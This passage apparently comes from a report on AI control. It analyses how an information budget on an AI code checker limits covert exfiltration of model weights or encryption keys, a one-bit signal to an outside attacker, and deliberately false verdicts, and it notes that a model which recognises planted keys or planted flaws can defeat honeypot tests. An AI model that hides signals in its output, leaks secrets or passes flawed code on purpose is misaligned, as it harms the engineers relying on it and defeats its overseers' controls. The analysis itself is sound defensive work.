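Operators might also pose as an outside accomplice to see whether the model responds. Schroeder de Witt warns that such tests stop working once agents can prove their identities to one another, because the operators can't pass for the real accomplice.

The table applies the procedure to the code checker, which can send up to 40,000 bits per run. The table's example for the one-bit signal is an attacker waiting to learn whether a release contains a certain flaw.

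| Harm | Bits needed | Who has to act | Does the budget prevent it? | Test | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹², or as few as 8 × 10¹⁰ after compression | Someone who can collect the verdicts and run the model | Yes, at small scale: it takes 2 million to 200 million runs | Measure the total output of all copies | Keep the weights out of the model's reach and investigate unusual volumes of output |
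| Leaked encryption key | 256 | Someone who can reach the data that the key protects | No: 156 keys fit in one run | Plant a fake key and watch for anyone using it | Keep keys out of the files and replace any that the model has read |
| One-bit signal about a flaw | 1 at most | An attacker with a plan ready | No: any useful output could carry it | Check whether outsiders can see verdicts, repairs or release times | Repair flaws before release and keep verdicts internal until then |
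| False verdict on a flawed file | None | An engineer who believes the verdict | No: nothing has to leak | Add files with known flaws and count how many the model misses | Have people or an unrelated model review the most sensitive files |

Whether a limit on information protects against weight theft depends on how many copies of the model are running. With 1,000 copies each completing a run every hour, 2 million runs would take only 83 days, so the operators should repeat the comparison whenever they expand the service.

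The tests for the key and the false verdict can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because a model that recognises a fake key may leave it alone, and one that recognises a planted flaw may report it while passing a real one. A random sample is also unlikely to catch a single false verdict unless it covers most of the files. If only 300 files handle passwords, payments or incoming network traffic, it makes more sense to review all of them and accept a greater risk on the other files.

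A budget can prevent the harm in the second row if the operators replace the key after every run. If they release only the sorted list of 11 files, the list is too short to leak a whole key in one run, and a later run can't supply the missing bits because the key has changed.

Reducing the number of permitted verdicts would help much less. A choice between "flawed" and "not flawed" would cut the limit from 40,000 bits to 10,000, which is still enough for 39 keys. The model could also send the one-bit signal or give the false verdict just as easily as before.
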